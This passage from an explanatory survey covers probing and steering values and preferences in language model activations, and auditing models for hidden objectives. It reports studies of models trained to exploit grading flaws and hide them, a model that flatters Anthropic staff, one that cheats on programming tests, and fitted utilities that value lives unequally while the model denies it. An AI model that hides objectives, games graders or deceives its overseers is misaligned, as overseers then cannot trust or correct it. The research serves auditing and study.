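The researchers used temporal-difference learning to train a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict this value from the activations in one layer. If the probe gives the model a 60% chance before a token and a 30% chance after it, training adjusts the probe to reduce this mismatch of −0.3. At the end, the actual reward replaces the next estimate.

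Xu and colleagues then removed most of the probe's inputs. Each input is a *neuron*, here meaning one coordinate of the layer's activations. They ranked the neurons by the total size of their connections to the probe and cut the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons left. They call the remaining neurons *value neurons* and found them in several models, on coding and instruction-following tasks as well as on maths.

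The predictions are only moderately accurate before the model starts to write. Xu and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was and 0.62 for using the length of the question. For the smallest model, question length was a better predictor than the value neurons on both sets. At this stage the state contains only the question, so the probe may only be detecting signs of difficulty. By the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

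There is a theoretical reason to expect values inside a model that chooses well. For an optimal maximum-entropy agent with temperature τ,

τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

By itself, this formula links the agent's choices only to its advantages. Cao and colleagues proved that any state values are compatible with a given policy if the rewards are unknown. But here the reward comes only at the end, and each token leads to exactly one next state. With γ = 1, Q(s, a) is therefore the value of the next state, and a token's probability shows how much that token changes the value. Real language models aren't optimal in this sense, and Xu and colleagues offer the formula as motivation, not proof.

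### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether value neurons matter more to a model than a critic does to a finished PPO agent. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they set the top 1% of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, and tested the model on MATH500, a set of maths problems on which it normally scores 75.2%. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of neurons chosen in other ways, including with a probe that predicts the next token and with Wanda, a method for finding the parts of a network that matter most.

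| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Next-token neurons removed | Wanda's choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed much less, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other.

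The model needs these neurons to solve maths problems. It may use an estimate of its own success as it reasons, or the neurons may carry something else that reasoning requires. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different sample answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons may also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could break the network regardless of what they represent.

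The recall tests don't rule this out, because a short factual answer has fewer steps over which errors can build up than a long calculation. An accuracy of 1.2% also looks more like general damage than the loss of a progress estimate. Small changes to the value neurons would be a better test. If the model uses these neurons to estimate its progress, lowering that estimate might make it abandon an approach that was working.

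### Using the model's estimate to train it

Developers can use an estimate of success even if the model doesn't use it. In reinforcement learning, the training program compares the reward for each answer with a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward for that question. PPO gets the baseline from a critic, which for language models is usually about as large as the model being trained and roughly doubles the computing resources needed. GRPO, another common method, uses the average reward for several answers to the same question, so each batch has room for fewer questions.

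Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, get the baseline from the activations of the model they are training. Their method, POISE, uses a linear probe that takes in activations from the end of the question and the end of the model's reasoning, along with measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The probe predicts the average reward over all the answers the model might give to that question, not the value of a particular unfinished answer.

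If the probe set the baseline for an answer using that answer's own activations, it could learn to recognise correct answers and set the baseline to 1 for them and 0 for wrong ones. Every advantage would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing. POISE therefore samples two answers to each question and uses the activations from each one to set the baseline for the other.

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with separately trained critics for four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on tasks including maths, coding and tool use. The probe was competitive with the critics and often more accurate, but its inputs included the reasoning and the uncertainty measures, which the critics didn't receive. In full training runs on two models, POISE outperformed DAPO, a leading variant of GRPO, with the same amount of computation.

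Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict how much each new paragraph changes the chance of success, and used it to choose between four possible continuations at every step. Accuracy on MATH500 averaged 72.3% over three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. In both studies, an outside program reads the estimate and acts on it. The results show that the activations contain information about value, but an agent can contain such information without acting on it, as the game-playing agents in the previous section did.

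### What fitted utilities predict

*Utility Engineering* used models' choices to fit utilities for 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes.

Orderly answers may have no connection with what a model does, so *Utility Engineering* also tested whether the utilities predict other judgements. One test used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations, two endings and the probabilities that connect them. Suppose one starting situation leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other 20% of the time, and the endings have utilities of 10 and 0. If the model values the starting situations only for where they lead, their utilities should be 7 and 2, by the same calculation as for a state value. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and it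 disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

In another test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance when there are many paintings, but the utilities still don't predict a large share of the answers. The questions were also hypothetical, so the answers don't show how the models would act.

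The fitted utilities can also conflict with a model's statements about itself. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. According to *Utility Engineering*, the same model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this kind of conflict in 24 models. They measured *stated* preferences by asking the models which of two values, such as truthfulness or privacy, matters more in general. They measured *revealed* preferences by giving the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action favours some values over others. They then ranked 16 values by each measure and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

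The result depended heavily on whether the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends".

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

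Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the rankings, which keeps only the comparisons in which a model clearly favors one value. On the general questions, 48% to 100% of a model's answers were neutral when it had that option. A forced choice between two values that a model rates almost equally is like a choice with a very small action gap, and a change of wording may be enough to reverse the answer.

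In the dilemmas, many models gave neutral answers so often that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. The low correlations in the last row are therefore poor evidence that models act against their stated values. The correlation of 0.7 describes only the preferences that passed the filter.

The researchers also tried to close the gap by showing each model its own stated ranking before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably help, and it consistently lowered the correlation for Claude models. Evidently, listing a model's priorities in the prompt is not enough to make the model follow them.

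### Preference vectors

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the activations of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, let it choose which one to complete, and fitted utilities to its choices from a pool of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of its description:

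predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations and w is the list of weights the probe learns. Gilg and colleagues call w the *preference vector*. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations for the missing topics were still 0.83 and 0.87.

A probe could predict utilities well without detecting any preference. If a model usually picks maths problems and avoids harmful requests, a probe that recognises only the subject of a task can predict many of the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained another probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what the text is about. This baseline predicted utilities less accurately than the probes trained on the models' own activations, especially for topics left out of training.

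In a stronger test, the researchers kept the task the same and changed the preference. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each, and supplied a response that carried out the request. They compared the scores with and without a prompt that told Gemma to play an evil character.

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
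| Text-only baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the preference vector gave the harmful tasks higher scores, but the text-only baseline didn't. The baseline's input was the whole conversation, including the persona prompt, so the text alone doesn't explain the reversal.

However, the clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only after the response. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the request in Gemma and at both points in Qwen. The text-only baseline also reversed its scores for true and false statements under some prompts that told the model to lie, so a text encoder can pick up some evaluation too.

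The probe detected a subtler change in both models. The researchers gave each model a ten-sentence biography and changed one sentence, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them dull. Out of 50 tasks, the probe ranked the one related to that sentence first in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that tracked only the task's content would have missed the change.

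### Steering choices with the preference vector

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether the preference vector affects choices. They added it to Gemma's activations for the first task description and subtracted it from those for the second. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the probability that Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

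The vector also worked under six other personas, although the researchers had trained the probe only on the default assistant. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so it doesn't just make the model follow the persona prompt more closely. Steering is better evidence that a model uses a valuation than removing value neurons is, because steering changed Gemma's choices without destroying its ability to choose.

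In Qwen, however, the same methods produced no comparable effect, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences more accurately than Gemma's. A probe can therefore predict preferences accurately without giving any control over choices. The researchers suggest that Qwen's different architecture may explain the result, or that the preferences of different personas may be more separate in larger models.

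It is also unclear exactly what the vector represents. It separates true statements from false ones, even though statements aren't tasks to choose between. Adding it raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, while subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests. A general sense of approval, which would include the utility of a task, could produce all these effects. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that also track preferences on ordinary tasks, and they don't claim that theirs is unique.

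The results for personas also complicate the idea that a model has a single valuation. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. The assistant's probe, applied to activations under the evil persona, predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24. The positive sign suggests that the personas share some mechanisms, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. When the researchers turned Qwen into a sadist through further training instead of a prompt, probes hardly transferred between the two versions.

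### How a probe's accuracy can mislead

Even a simple accuracy figure can be badly wrong. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested whether a language model's activations show which of two replies a person preferred. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a small network trained to read the activations, but the third version corrected this to 64.7%.

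Most of the original accuracy came from the order of the replies. During testing, the preferred reply always came first, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. Suppose the content of the replies contributes −1 to the score, favouring the wrong reply, and the preferred reply's position contributes +1.5. The total is +0.5, so the pair counts as correct. When Kirin put the preferred reply second in every pair, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. Scoring each pair in both orders and averaging removes the bias.

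A linear probe had a different problem, and its reported accuracy fell from 84.5% to 61.5%. The original test data came from the same pairs of replies as the training data. The second version cut off the ends of long conversations, which contained the only difference between the two replies, so 7.7% of the test pairs became identical. This lowered the probe's measured accuracy by four to five percentage points. The corrected probe still beats the rule of picking the longer reply, which is right 51.8% of the time.

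Kirin also withdrew a claim that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. For a linear probe,

w · (x₁ − x₂) = w · x₁ − w · x₂

so a probe trained on the difference between two replies is also giving each reply its own score. It can't show whether the model values replies separately or only compares them. Kirin tried to settle this with two nonlinear networks. One that read both replies together reached 65.6%, and one that scored them separately reached 64.9%, a difference too small to decide the matter.

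These are human preferences, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the model shares them. A model can contain information about what people like, just as it contains information about the weather. Gilg and colleagues avoided the main errors in Kirin's first version by varying the order of the tasks and testing the probe on separate ones. They also used the model's own choices, so their probe is a more direct test of what the model prefers.

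### Finding an objective that a model conceals

A model that has learned to hide its objective may reveal little about it through its ordinary choices. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective, and three succeeded. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and notes that such contests are hard to repeat because participants can't take part again once they know the answer.

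Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with a language model and had it investigate 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The models had learned their behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and had then been trained in one of two ways not to confess it. The investigator could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one other tool. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

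| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that force the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Chat was enough to find behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery. Chat usually failed with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. The investigator also made this model write the user's messages, a technique Marks and colleagues had introduced in their own audit. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, a trace of its training data. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 attempts.

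Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that only generated prompts.

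The benefit of internal tools depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by almost 4 points. The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator didn't work out what the model was doing.

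Finding a hidden behaviour also doesn't establish the valuation behind it. A model may praise Anthropic's researchers because it favours an outcome that praise would bring about, or because it learned to produce praise in that situation, and everything the investigator saw fits both explanations.

### Comparing the activations of two models

Some researchers compare two models directly, an approach called *model diffing*. The simplest method runs the same text through a model before and after additional training and subtracts one set of activations from the other. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an investigator agent could use these differences to identify the purpose of the additional training. It did about equally well when the earlier model had not yet been trained as a chatbot, although the total difference between the models is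 then much larger.

The text used for the comparison could reveal the answer, a problem the text-only baseline also addresses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore uses only neutral prompts to test a method that describes activation differences in words. These prompts never mention the hidden word or elicit the trained behaviour, so any clue to the training has to come from the activations.

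Subtraction doesn't work for models with different architectures, because their neurons don't correspond. A *crosscoder* learns a shared set of features for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a version that reserves some features for each model, and reports that this version finds more features related to meaningful differences in behaviour. The method can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for.

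These methods have worked best on models with narrow additional training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more gradually. A difference in activations may also reflect a topic or writing style rather than a preference. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reviews evidence that additional training mostly adjusts mechanisms a model already has. Two versions of a model might therefore differ only in how they weigh the same considerations, and a comparison that looks for new features could miss this.

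Fitted utilities allow a more direct comparison of two models' preferences. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had more similar utilities, possibly because their training data overlap. But this similarity is an average over hundreds of outcomes, so two models with very similar utilities can still make opposite choices between options that each model rates almost equally, as B and C do at the fork.
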